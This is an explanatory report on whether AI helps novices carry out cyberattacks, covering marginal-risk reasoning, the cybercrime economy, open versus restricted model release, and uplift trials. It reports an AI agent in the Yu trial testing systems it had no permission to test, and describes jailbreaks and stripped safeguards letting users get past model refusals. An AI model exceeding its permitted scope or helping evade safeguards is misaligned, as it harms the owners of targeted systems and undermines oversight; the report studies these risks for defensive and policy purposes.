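Attention hazards also complicate estimates of marginal risk. A publication can add risk even if its contents were already available, because attackers may not have found the information or noticed its importance.

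Defenders can't prepare for an ability they haven't heard of. Bostrom catalogs the harms of information without weighing them against its benefits. By late 2026, AI hacking was in the general news, so one more benchmark score probably taught criminals little. An announcement that a model was unusually good at breaking one kind of product would be more useful, both to criminals and to the people who have to fix the product.

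Another of Bostrom's arguments, about military research, fits AI well. If a country can keep its weapons secret for only about one generation, inventing new generations faster does little to extend its lead and mostly speeds up the arming of both sides. Leading AI companies may be in this position if open-weight models keep following theirs by a few months. Each advance by these companies would then bring forward the date when everyone has the same ability, no matter who was allowed to use the original model.

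### How well the premises hold up

It is plausible that more people want to attack than know how, but nobody has a good count, because people who want to hack but lack the skill leave little trace. Intent can also be hard to determine. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief when it was breached, says in *A Different Uber Post Mortem* (2023) that his team met the hackers, who were 19 and 20, and did not consider them criminals. Prosecutors charged Sullivan over his handling of the breach, so he had reason to describe the hackers kindly.

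The number of people who intend to attack may also change. If AI motivates novices to keep going, as Aguirre and colleagues suggest, some people who were merely curious may become attackers. Intent and ability are separate factors in the formula, but making an attack easier could raise both.

The claim that lack of skill held people back is much easier to challenge, because it concerns what people would have done if they had known how, which is difficult to observe. Sulmeyer (2026) offers some support in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, arguing that a shortage of experts has done the most to limit the strategic effects of cyber operations. But that argument is about powerful organizations that need more experts. It does not show that thousands of beginners would have launched attacks if they had had the right tool. Beginners could already download attack programs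 in the 1990s, and they could also pay for help, as the Uber hackers did.

The evidence that AI supplies skill is stronger and has changed quickly. Most participants in RAND's 2025 trial could not finish the harder challenges even with a chatbot. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to AI agents, which solved them with little guidance. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can now carry out such attacks. However, the researchers ran the agents themselves, so they are assuming that a novice would have managed as well.

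Agents matter more than chatbots partly because an attacker has to get through every stage of an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has five stages and a beginner has a 50% chance of getting through each. The chance of getting through all five is about 3%. A tool that guaranteed success at one stage would only double this to about 6%. A tool that raised the chance at every stage to 80% would increase it to about 33%.

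The other premise open to challenge is that defenses will not keep up. This is a forecast that depends on what thousands of organizations decide to do. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), by the US think tank CNAS, gives the usual reason for pessimism, that defenders have to protect everything while attackers need to succeed only once. CNAS adds that attackers can better tolerate unreliable AI. If a thief's AI agent crashes a server, the thief can try another victim, but a hospital whose agent crashes a server has shut down its own systems.

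Yet CNAS also says that AI has traditionally helped defenders. Meyers, who is worried about unskilled attackers, told ABC News that AI has found no new types of vulnerability and that "we know how to defend against this stuff." In their joint statement *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) expect AI to improve defense "over time," but warn that it is already shortening the gap between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation.

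The agencies tell organizations to install patches faster, replace unsupported systems and limit who can access important ones. As Schneier points out, security professionals have given such advice for decades, and it came up at the 1998 Senate hearing where L0pht testified, but knowing what to do has not been enough. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from CSIS, another US think tank, makes the premise conditional: attackers will outpace patches if defenders continue to work mostly at human speed or make too little use of AI. That seems better, because the premise could easily be false for a browser maker with its own security team and true for a small shop that hasn't updated its website in years.

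Even if all four premises are true, limits on access may not help much. Schneier expects open models without safeguards to spread from person to person, as script kiddies' tools did, and thinks that having AI companies report malicious users would gain "a few months at best." He would rather use AI for defense. CyberScoop reports that the Five Eyes agencies expect advanced hacking abilities to become broadly available within the year despite companies' restrictions. Security researcher Eric Rescorla (2026) considers preventing misuse by sophisticated users impractical.

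The argument for limits is mainly about unsophisticated users. A safeguard that an expert can get around in an afternoon may still stop many beginners, at least until someone publishes a jailbreak they can copy.

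## The view that skill was not the main limit on attacks

A person can accept that AI now does skilled work and still doubt that it will create many new attackers. On this view, most attacks never needed much skill. They succeed because organizations leave known weaknesses unfixed and lose control of their passwords. Most people don't carry out attacks because they don't want to, fear arrest, or can't see how to make money from a break-in.

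### Known weaknesses and stolen passwords

The US telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly study of data breaches. Its 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. Exploiting vulnerabilities was already the most common way for attackers to get in, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of vulnerabilities that attackers already use, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix was 43 days.

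Some attackers don't need a vulnerability. Criminals known as initial access brokers package stolen passwords and sell them to ransomware gangs, who can then "simply buy their way in," as Help Net Security puts it.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) gives the most detailed case that skill matters little. It describes how cybercrime changed from a craft into a service industry. Toolmakers first sold programs that were hard to use, then found it more profitable to run the programs for their customers. Most cybercrime now relies on ready-made code and services. Technical skill brings status among hackers but contributes little to commercial success.

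To see whether AI had changed this, the researchers searched underground forums and found 97,895 threads mentioning AI from the release of ChatGPT to December 2025. They analyzed about 3,200 closely. They found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability. Beginners got little from AI coding tools and did better with ready-made scripts. In much of the discussion of "Dark AI" (chatbots sold as having no safeguards), people were asking for free access.

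### What limits a criminal business

Hughes and colleagues use a six-stage model of how a new kind of cybercrime grows. The crime needs the right preconditions, then people who can overcome the barriers to entry, then a way to expand. Bottlenecks and defenders may slow it down, and eventually it runs out of victims or customers. Lack of skill is a barrier to entry, so a tool that supplies skill helps at only one of the six stages.

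The bottlenecks are often dull tasks, such as managing customers, keeping servers running and getting the money out without losing it to the police or another criminal. Even a successful ransomware attack may earn nothing, since 69% of the victims in Verizon's data didn't pay. When the researchers added forum posts up to July 2026, they found that AI coding had become common, but people kept announcing finished products and then complaining that they couldn't make money from them. Some fraudsters were also doing low-paid manual work.

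Motive also limits attacks. Technology companies compete for people with the skills to attack, and many of those people take legal jobs. Newcomers to hacking forums value the companionship of other hackers as much as the knowledge, and a chatbot doesn't provide that companionship. Fear of arrest is harder to document because the people it deters leave little trace.

The forum study has two important gaps. It covers only forums that anyone can join, so it could miss closed groups and people who find a method that works and keep it to themselves. The researchers reply that a useful new method would normally lead to a market in tools and tutorials, and they found no such market. The data also end three months before CrowdStrike published its findings on the Korean banks.

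The study also leaves open why AI changed little. Skill may never have been the main limit, or AI may not yet have given beginners the skill they lacked. The forum posts often support the second explanation, since newcomers complained that they needed expertise to get anything useful out of the models. Cisco Talos, the research arm of the security company Cisco, likewise found in 2026 that an attacker's existing skill had a large effect on what they could do with AI. Both findings suggest that there won't be many new attackers for now, but also that skill still matters. Better models might create many more attackers if the second explanation is right, but not if the first is.

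Safeguards could be a third explanation. From late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and soon stopped working, and Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards do slow beginners down. Cisco Talos found that safeguards gave little protection and that most attackers could persuade the models to help. But the two studies looked at different people. Talos examined files that attackers had left behind, so it would have missed many of those who gave up.

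### Faster attacks of familiar kinds

If skill was not the main limit, AI should mostly speed up attacks that people already knew how to carry out. Some evidence supports this. Shea, an editor at TechTarget, describes a report in which fewer than 2.5% of attackers' AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. According to the report, this finding might be out of date by publication. Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian told ABC News that speed was the main difference ARTEX had made.

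### How to estimate marginal risk

Both sides can point to the same break-in, so it helps to ask what would have happened without the AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, offer a method for answering this. They designed it for open-weight models, but it works for any model or tool. Here are its six steps, applied to an unskilled person attacking an unpatched system:

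1. **Define the threat.** A person with no security training wants to steal customer records from a small company. Its web server has a well-known vulnerability, and a patch has been available for three months.
2. **Estimate the risk without the model.** The beginner could search for a free exploit or pay someone to help. More experienced criminals may already be looking for servers with this flaw.
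3. **List the existing defenses.** The company could install the patch. It might also have monitoring that notices an intruder, or keep the records on a separate machine.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** If a free exploit works on this server, AI saves the beginner some time. If the exploit fails because the server has an unusual setup, the beginner would probably have given up, but an agent might fix the problem.
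5. **Consider how easily defenders can respond.** The patch stops attacks through this flaw whether or not the attacker uses AI, and AI might help the company find other servers that need it.
6. **State the assumptions.** The low estimate of added risk assumes that free exploits usually work and that the company will install the patch soon.

The added risk in this example is therefore small if a ready-made exploit works and potentially large if it doesn't. A real case suggests that AI can help when no ready-made exploit works. Cisco found that a French-speaking hacker had used an AI tool to turn public information about a serious flaw called React2Shell into an automated system for stealing passwords, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Cisco assumes that the hacker was a beginner or intermediate software developer, who may have known much more than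 the beginner in the example.

The added risk also depends on who else would attack the server. The beginner makes little difference to the company if skilled criminals would have broken in the next week anyway, but accounts for nearly all the risk if nobody else would have bothered.

Kapoor and colleagues applied their method to seven studies of how people might misuse open models and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of its steps. In their own analysis of one area of computer security, automated vulnerability detection, they judged that open models added little risk. But they assumed that defenders would keep their access to better tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defense. The patching figures cast doubt on the assumption that defenders would invest.

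The method doesn't weigh a model's risks against its benefits, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. It can also mislead when developers release models often. If testers compare each new model only with those already available, every release may seem to add little, even if ten releases together add a lot.

### An early assessment by stage of attack

In *Hacking with AI*, a February 2024 report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Hamin and Scott (2024) asked where AI helped skilled attackers and where it helped unskilled ones. They reviewed published research and ran a small experiment in June 2023. Four people, three of whom had never written code, played hacking games using either ChatGPT or Google for help.

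ChatGPT supplied simple commands well, but on harder tasks it made mistakes that beginners couldn't spot. In one case it reversed a 30-character string and got 25 characters right, including those at the beginning and end, so the answer looked correct at a glance. A false answer led one participant to spend more than an hour on the wrong approach.

The first three columns below give their judgments. The last compares them with the evidence from late 2026.

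| Stage | Did AI help skilled attackers? | Did AI help unskilled attackers? | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Maybe | Yes | Still reasonable |
| Tricking people, for example with fake emails | Yes | Yes | Still reasonable |
| Finding vulnerabilities | No | No | Overtaken |
| Moving further into a network | No | Maybe, if reliable enough | Overtaken in simulations |
| Stealing or locking files | No | Maybe, if reliable enough | Partly overtaken |
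| Avoiding detection | No | No | Uncertain |

Hamin and Scott expected AI to get better at finding vulnerabilities, and it did. They also wrote that there was no evidence yet that a model could carry out several stages of an attack by itself. There was evidence by April 2026, when Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack.

Real attackers have also started using AI for later stages of attacks. Anthropic studied people who had misused its models over a year, and rated 33% of them as at least a medium risk in the first half and 56% in the second. The increase came mostly from those using AI for more harmful activities, such as moving through networks. The ratings are Anthropic's own and cover only people it caught.

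Hamin and Scott also judged in 2024 that, for many tasks, ordinary hacking tools still helped would-be attackers more than AI did. AI agents can now run those tools for the user, so comparing the tools with AI makes less sense than it did. But Hamin and Scott's point that criminals can buy ransomware instead of writing it still counts against the idea that AI gives criminals something new.

### If only some thefts can pay

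The expected-harm formula, which multiplies the number of attackers by their attempts, success rate and damage, assumes that every successful attack does the same damage. Suppose instead that criminals can turn only 80 thefts a year into money, because there are only so many buyers for stolen data and people who can launder the proceeds. Suppose also that a theft does $50,000 of damage if the thief can profit from it and none otherwise. The formula becomes:

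**expected harm per year = the smaller of (successful thefts, thefts that can pay) × damage per theft**

These invented numbers show what happens when the number of attackers grows fivefold:

| | Before public AI | After public AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 1,000 |
| Successful thefts | 100 | 500 |
| Thefts that can pay | 80 | 80 |
| Expected harm per year | $4 million | $4 million |

Harm stays the same. Five times as many attackers now split the same takings, so the average attacker earns 80% less and some will probably quit.

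This argument works only if the limit is a fixed number of thefts, and it may be closer to a fixed share. A ransomware gang doesn't need to find a buyer, because it asks the victim to pay. If 31% of victims pay, as in Verizon's data, five times as many attacks would bring roughly five times as many payments. The limit also doesn't apply to spies or vandals, who aren't trying to make money. And AI might raise the limit, since Hughes and colleagues found that criminals were using AI more successfully for organization and automation than for hacking.

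### Why speed and volume still matter

The calculation also treats a theft that earns nothing as harmless, but the victim still has to investigate, repair systems and warn customers. If this costs $10,000 each time, total harm in the example rises from $4.2 million to $8.2 million, even though the criminals make no more money than before.

Attacks can become more dangerous without being new. Schneier on Security argues that AI would change the balance if it were much better than people at even one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication. Speed alone can leave defenders too little time to react. ABC News reports that, according to the FBI, some ARTEX attacks took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining high-level access.

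As Sanabria's argument about the shortage of attackers suggests, poor upkeep is also more dangerous when there are more attackers. If each attacker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying a particular company's unpatched server in a given year, and everyone who tries gets in, the chance of a break-in that year is 18% with 200 attackers and 63% with 1,000. Hamin and Scott noted in 2024 that there was little reason to think attackers had already found every weakness, and they doubted that organizations would cope well with a surge in even unsophisticated attacks.

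Anthropic went further, concluding in a threat report that AI had removed state-backed hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. This is hard to reconcile with Cisco's finding that novices had limited success. One possible explanation is that many lone criminals were already capable but lacked a team.

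The Korean bank attacks show why it is hard to name a single main limit. Meyers said both that AI did "all of it" and that weak security let the attacker in, and these remarks are compatible. According to Moon, the AI tools found and exploited flaws in websites, which used to take specialist knowledge. But several of the institutions were breached through systems for employees or loan brokers, and Meyers said companies leave such systems exposed when they test only their central banking system. The attacker would probably have failed without AI, but might have failed even with it if those systems had been better protected. The banks could have fixed them without waiting for anyone to restrict a model.

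## The view that openness protects better than secrecy

Supporters of openness want security flaws, hacking tools and AI models to be public, even though criminals will use them too. They expect criminals to get these things anyway, through an open-weight model, a jailbreak or a stolen account. Far more people want to protect computers than to break into them, and they obey restrictions that criminals ignore. Secrecy also protects people unequally, because a large bank may get early access to a strong model while a small clinic, an independent researcher or a foreign government has to wait.

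A single repair can also protect more people than a single attack harms. If a volunteer finds a flaw in a widely used program, one patch protects everyone who installs it, whereas a thief who finds the same flaw still has to break into each victim's system.

### Who finds a flaw first

Suppose that many people are searching one program for flaws and are all equally good at it. Then:

**share of flaws attackers find first = attackers ÷ (attackers + defenders)**

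The numbers below are invented.

| | Defenders searching | Attackers searching | Flaws attackers find first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the model | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Access is restricted, but attackers get around it | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| Access is restricted, and most attackers stay out | 30 | 2 | 6% |

Restriction shuts out the same 60 defenders in both cases, but it makes things worse in one and better in the other. Defenders' greater numbers therefore aren't enough to show that openness is safer. Restriction helps if it keeps out a larger share of the attackers than of the defenders. The example also covers only finding the flaw, and a defender who finds one still has to get it fixed.

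### Kerckhoffs's principle and full disclosure

The idea that security shouldn't depend on secrecy comes from military codes. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for army ciphers. Armies had begun to use the telegraph and needed ciphers that did not rely on codebooks an enemy could capture. His second rule, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a cipher should not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if the enemy obtained it. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can change, has to stay secret. An army that loses a key can pick a new one the same day, without having to invent another cipher and retrain everyone as it would if a secret design leaked.

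Kerckhoffs's principle is that designers should build systems that stay safe after their designs are published. It does not imply that publication makes a weak system safe, or that everyone should have a tool for breaking ciphers. People who cite it in favor of releasing AI models need a further argument.

The full-disclosure movement argued for openness about software flaws. In the 1990s, researchers who reported flaws privately often found that the maker ignored them, so some began to publish the details on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which started in 1993. They claimed that makers fix only what is public. Schneier later gave an economic reason. A flaw mostly harms the maker's customers, so the maker has little reason to spend money on fixing it until publicity threatens its reputation.

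Software makers objected that the published details also helped attackers. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called publishing them "information anarchy" and blamed it for helping the people who wrote worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. Coordinated disclosure later kept the threat of publication but gave makers time to prepare a patch.

### When publishing helps defenders more

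The same arguments came up in AI in 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of its text-writing model GPT-2 because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe how both sides borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its approach an experiment in "responsible disclosure," another name for coordinated disclosure. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two master's students who recreated GPT-2 and released their version, objected that delays for software flaws often last only about a month. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticized the delay by saying such models weren't dangerous. He later said they were dangerous, but that researchers needed access to build protections.

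Shevlane and Dafoe, then both at the University of Oxford, doubted that lessons about software flaws applied to AI. They proposed judging a publication by how much it adds to what attackers and defenders can do. The table compares a software flaw with AI that imitates people, the misuse they discuss most.

| Question | Software flaw | AI that imitates people |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers learn it anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries | Some governments might, but many others lack the experts and computing power |
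| Can attackers use what they learn? | Easily if someone publishes a working exploit | Easily if researchers release a finished tool, less easily from a paper alone |
| Do defenders need to hear about it? | Often, because a program may have many hidden flaws | Less often, because large technology companies have their own AI researchers |
| Is there a good fix? | Usually, because a patch removes the flaw | Often not, because the weakness may be an ordinary social habit |
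| Will the fix spread? | Often automatically, over the internet | Slowly, because many people have to change what they do |

They expected AI to differ mainly because of the last two rows. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The scam worked because people recognize each other by voice, and no one can patch that useful habit as they would patch software.

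Shevlane and Dafoe saw two problems with relying on software to detect AI-made speech or text. Attackers can train their AI to get past a detector. Even a detector that works may be impractical, since catching fake voices could mean monitoring everyone's calls and wrongly flagging real people.

They found similar differences outside AI. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Publishing how to enrich uranium would have been worse, because that knowledge does little to help people protect themselves from a nuclear bomb.

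How much people gain from a publication depends on their skill. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not capable enough to discover it themselves. Finished exploit code extends this zone to unskilled attackers who rely on other people's tools. Access to a model's files matters most to people who couldn't afford to train a model themselves, including small defenders as well as small-time criminals.

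Shevlane and Dafoe directly challenge the claim that attackers will get the capability anyway. Publishing something adds less risk if attackers would discover it themselves, but Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept the excuse that another researcher will publish it soon. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. Otherwise each developer of open-weight models can justify a release by pointing to the next developer, and all of them will release their models.

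They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in "a significant fraction of cases." They left out other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and scientific progress.

They were writing about AI that deceives people, whereas much of the worry in 2026 is about AI that attacks software. Software can be patched, which makes openness look better than it did in their analysis. But a published flaw needs only one patch, while a released model may find hundreds of flaws in programs from unrelated developers, and each flaw needs its own patch.

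### What defenders gained in 2026

A program proven secure would come close to Kerckhoffs's ideal, since attackers could study it with the best available model and still find no way in. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem took a step toward this by having Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (shared code that other programs use). The project took a few weeks, while such proofs used to take experts years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

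Developers normally look for crashes by fuzz testing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs. This can find flaws but can't show that none remain, because it can't cover every input as a proof does. An input of only ten bytes has about 1.2 trillion trillion possible values, and trying them all at a million a second would take 38 billion years.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how Anthropic took existing fuzz tests and restated what each was supposed to show as a mathematical property of the finished program. Claude then wrote a proof, and Rocq, a program that checks proofs, verified every step. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library. They establish that the test programs will not crash, misuse memory or fail their built-in checks on any input under 64 megabytes.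 Claude also patched some bugs.

The proofs don't show that the libraries are free of other bugs. A program can run without crashing and still show one customer's records to another. Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification but points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that verified systems can still have bugs.

The proofs also assume a simplified computer that does one thing at a time and uses a RISC-V chip. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 chips, which are harder to describe mathematically. The security firms Zellic and V12 have since used leading AI models, guided by human experts, to produce what they believe is the first published proof covering a complete run of a certain type of Linux program on x86 (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Their work is better evidence for openness than Anthropic's,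 because it shows outsiders using such models for defense and sharing the result. It doesn't show that a small company without experts could do the same.

Microsoft fixed a larger number of flaws, 1,413 on October 13, according to Kovacs (2026), *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*. It fixed 1,261 in all of 2020, its busiest year before 2026. Microsoft credits language models for finding so many, according to Krebs (2026), *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*.

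These fixes don't fit the old claim that software makers fix only publicly known flaws. Of the more than 1,400 flaws, Krebs mentions one that attackers were already using and one that someone had published beforehand. Supporters of full disclosure could reply that Microsoft acts early because it knows others may find and publish the flaws.

The number of fixes is also a poor measure of how many attacks they prevented. Krebs reports that Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-October, but that only 26 Microsoft flaws had appeared that year in the US government's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to use. Perhaps most of the flaws would never have attracted an attacker, or perhaps the patches arrived in time. The number of fixes doesn't show how many flaws remain, either. One of Krebs' readers suggested that the increase in fixes might only mean that Microsoft had put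 more people to work on a large backlog.

It also isn't clear that openness led to the fixes. The surge in fixes followed the release of powerful security models by Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Stack's *Microsoft shatters Patch Tuesday record with nearly 1,000 fixes released* (2026). Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, so supporters of restricted release can cite the same fixes as evidence that giving approved defenders a head start works.

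### Who decides who may defend themselves

Some objections to restriction are about power. If a company gives its strongest model only to approved users, it decides whose software gets the best protection, and its home government may influence who is approved. Someone who is refused may have no one to appeal to.

Jeremy Howard, an Australian AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in 2023 that licensing powerful models would concentrate power in the few organizations allowed to use them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a similar argument in 2024 and added that if AI were widely available, large institutions could use their greater computing power to hold off small groups of criminals. In 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

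Zuckerberg and Li had their own reasons to favor openness. Meta was giving away its models to compete with OpenAI and Google, and Chinese companies produce most of the best open-weight models. In 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. None of this refutes the argument about power. A hospital in a country on bad terms with the United States has good reason to want a model that no American company can switch off.

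Open-weight models only partly remove this dependence. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, so the hospital still relies on one of them to release the next version. But the hospital can keep using the version it has and search its own software for flaws without showing the code to anyone.

The argument about power is separate from the question of whether openness reduces crime. A person could expect open models to cause more break-ins and still prefer them to letting a few companies choose who gets protection. Someone else could share the worry about power but want a public body to decide who gets access.

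The Five Eyes governments' own advice adds to the case for wide access. In a June 2026 statement, their cyber security agencies urge organizations to use AI to detect vulnerabilities earlier and respond faster, since attackers already use it. Organizations without access to the strongest models have to follow this advice with weaker ones. The Next Web's *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away* notes that the statement includes no deadline or regulatory mechanism and leaves the response to national agencies and individual organizations.

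### Slow repairs and permanent releases

Critics of openness reply that finding flaws is now much faster than fixing them. Once a patch is written, companies often test it before installing it to make sure it doesn't break other software. Krebs reports that Microsoft's huge batches of updates have put extra strain on the teams that do this testing. AI can help with the testing, but a hospital or factory may still have to wait for a safe time to restart its machines.

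Some systems never get a patch. Microsoft planned to stop updating Windows 10 in October 2025, but extended free updates by a year after complaints, and later by another year. The flaw that attackers were already using in October 2026 affected both Windows 10 and its successor, Windows 11. If someone finds a similar flaw after the updates end, the published description may help Windows 11 users install a fix while showing attackers how to break into Windows 10 machines. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies call unsupported systems "strategic liabilities," and these systems often belong to the small organizations that openness is supposed to protect.

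An open-weight release is also permanent, since the maker can't withdraw the copies that people have downloaded. Others can remove the model's safeguards or connect it to a better harness, so it may become more dangerous after its maker has tested it.

The agencies warn that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years." In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe could reasonably treat a patch that took a few weeks as quick. By late 2026 an open-weight model could turn some published Firefox fixes into working exploits before the fixes reached users. A developer that relied on such an assumption when it released a model can't take the model back if the assumption fails, though a company can respond by patching faster.

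A developer that is unsure whether to release a model has good reason to wait, because it can't undo a release. But while it waits, defenders without access to a comparable model go on missing flaws that this one would have found. A released model also becomes less useful to attackers as defenders find and fix the flaws it can detect, except on machines that nobody updates.

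## Does AI help a novice succeed? What the trials found

Much of the disagreement over whether to release or restrict AI models is about how much they help beginners. Benchmarks can't settle this, because the researchers who run them know what to ask for and can usually tell when a model has gone wrong. In uplift trials, researchers give AI to other people and measure how well those people do.

### How an uplift trial works

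In a randomized trial, researchers recruit people, decide by chance who gets AI, and give everyone the same tasks. Chance assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, so researchers can attribute later differences to the AI, according to UK AISI, which has used this design to study ordinary office work. If people chose for themselves whether to use AI, those who picked it might already be more skilled or more determined.

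Luck can still produce a difference. Suppose 17 of 40 novices with AI break into a practice system, compared with 10 of 40 without it. Even if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large (17.5 percentage points) about one time in ten. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if chance would produce it less than one time in twenty. With 160 people in each group and the same success rates, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in a thousand.

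Very hard tasks make this problem worse because hardly anyone in either group succeeds. In each of the invented cases below, AI doubles the success rate. The last column shows how many people each group needs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | about 40 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
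| 2% | 4% | about 1,140 |

A trial with 80 people in each group would probably detect the doubling in the first case and miss it in the last. A non-significant result therefore doesn't mean that AI made no difference. Researchers can learn more from hard tasks if they record how far each person got, instead of counting only those who finished.

Trials of any size can have other problems. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes several, based on interviews with 16 people who have experience running such trials. Researchers cannot recruit real criminals, so students and professionals stand in for them. People in the group without AI can cheat by opening a chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial can rarely get the drug themselves. Companies also update their models while a trial is running, and one interviewee noticed that the same model had started refusing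 more requests.

Another interviewee pointed out that people who have never used AI may gain little from it, but might succeed on the same task after six months of practice. A "novice" can be new to hacking, new to AI, or both, and a trial that mixes these groups may produce an average that isn't accurate for any of them.

### RAND's trial with chatbots

RAND's trial for AISI ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Aguirre and colleagues gave half of their 157 participants access to AI, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half worked without AI. The participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds. They attempted three chains of challenges, and each chain made up a complete attack.

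Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Across the three chains, most of the gains from AI in finishing a whole attack were not statistically significant.

The easiest chain is more informative because more people could finish it. AI raised the share who finished it by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. This fits other studies in which AI helps weaker performers most, but Aguirre and colleagues call the evidence limited. The 13-point difference is even less certain than either figure because chance affects both. Technical participants may also have had less room to improve on an easy task.

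Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. These figures exclude everyone who failed, and AI may have changed who finished. If it helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have failed, they would have lowered the AI group's average speed, and the true time saving would be larger than the measured one.

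Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those (about one AI user in five) needed three or more follow-ups. Refusals slowed people down, so the trial measured what they could do with the models and safeguards together. That is the right test for someone using a commercial chatbot, but the result may underestimate what the same person could do with an equally good open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

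The "onboarding" effect suggests that AI may also make beginners more persistent. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for this as well as patch known vulnerabilities. A persistent beginner who never completes an attack can still cause trouble, for example by crashing a server.

### The same challenges with an agent

Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same challenges to an agent, Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, instead of to people with chatbots. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. Participants in the original trial had eight hours.

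The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge. They stepped in only occasionally, when a process got stuck.

This is good evidence that the harder challenges no longer require an expert, but it doesn't measure how novices would do, because the researchers ran the agent themselves. Their instructions may have been simple, but they knew that every challenge had a solution, and they recognized when a process was stuck. A beginner might take the same delay as a sign that the target was secure and give up. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some people would still find Claude Code daunting to install, but they expect this barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can help with the installation.

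One agent also used progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved it time and money. The researchers see this as a warning about real systems that nobody has fully cleaned up after a break-in. This head start also made at least one run easier than starting from scratch.

### Experienced testers with an agent

A trial published in November 2026 did give people an agent, but they weren't novices. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing. They paired people of similar experience and gave AI to one member of each pair, chosen at random. Everyone spent eight hours testing a copy of the same simulated company network. The AI group used Claude Code connected to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, and the others had no AI.

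Participants reported each weakness they found. Experts rejected claims that lacked enough evidence and gave each of the others one to eight points, depending on severity. The researchers also let the agent work on the network by itself.

| | People with AI | People without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
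| Highest score | 135 | 158 | 76 |
| Found a weakness on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Tested systems they had no permission to test | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, a result that would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. The highest score overall, however, came from someone working without AI. The AI cost roughly $7.50 per person, about 5% of what the researchers paid each participant.

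Yu and colleagues found a much clearer effect than RAND did, with about a quarter as many people. Much of the difference is probably because the agent could do the work, not just describe it. The scoring also helped, because participants got credit for every weakness even if they never took control of the network, while RAND's main results depended on whether people finished a whole attack. Matching people by experience reduced the role of luck.

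The agent working alone scored higher than the average person in either group, but it never got past the outer part of the network. It kept working on one application, while 12 of the 13 AI users who got inside went through a different one. Participants could redirect their agents. When one participant's agent reported that it had run out of ways in, the participant told it to keep looking, and it found one and reached the internal network. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped.

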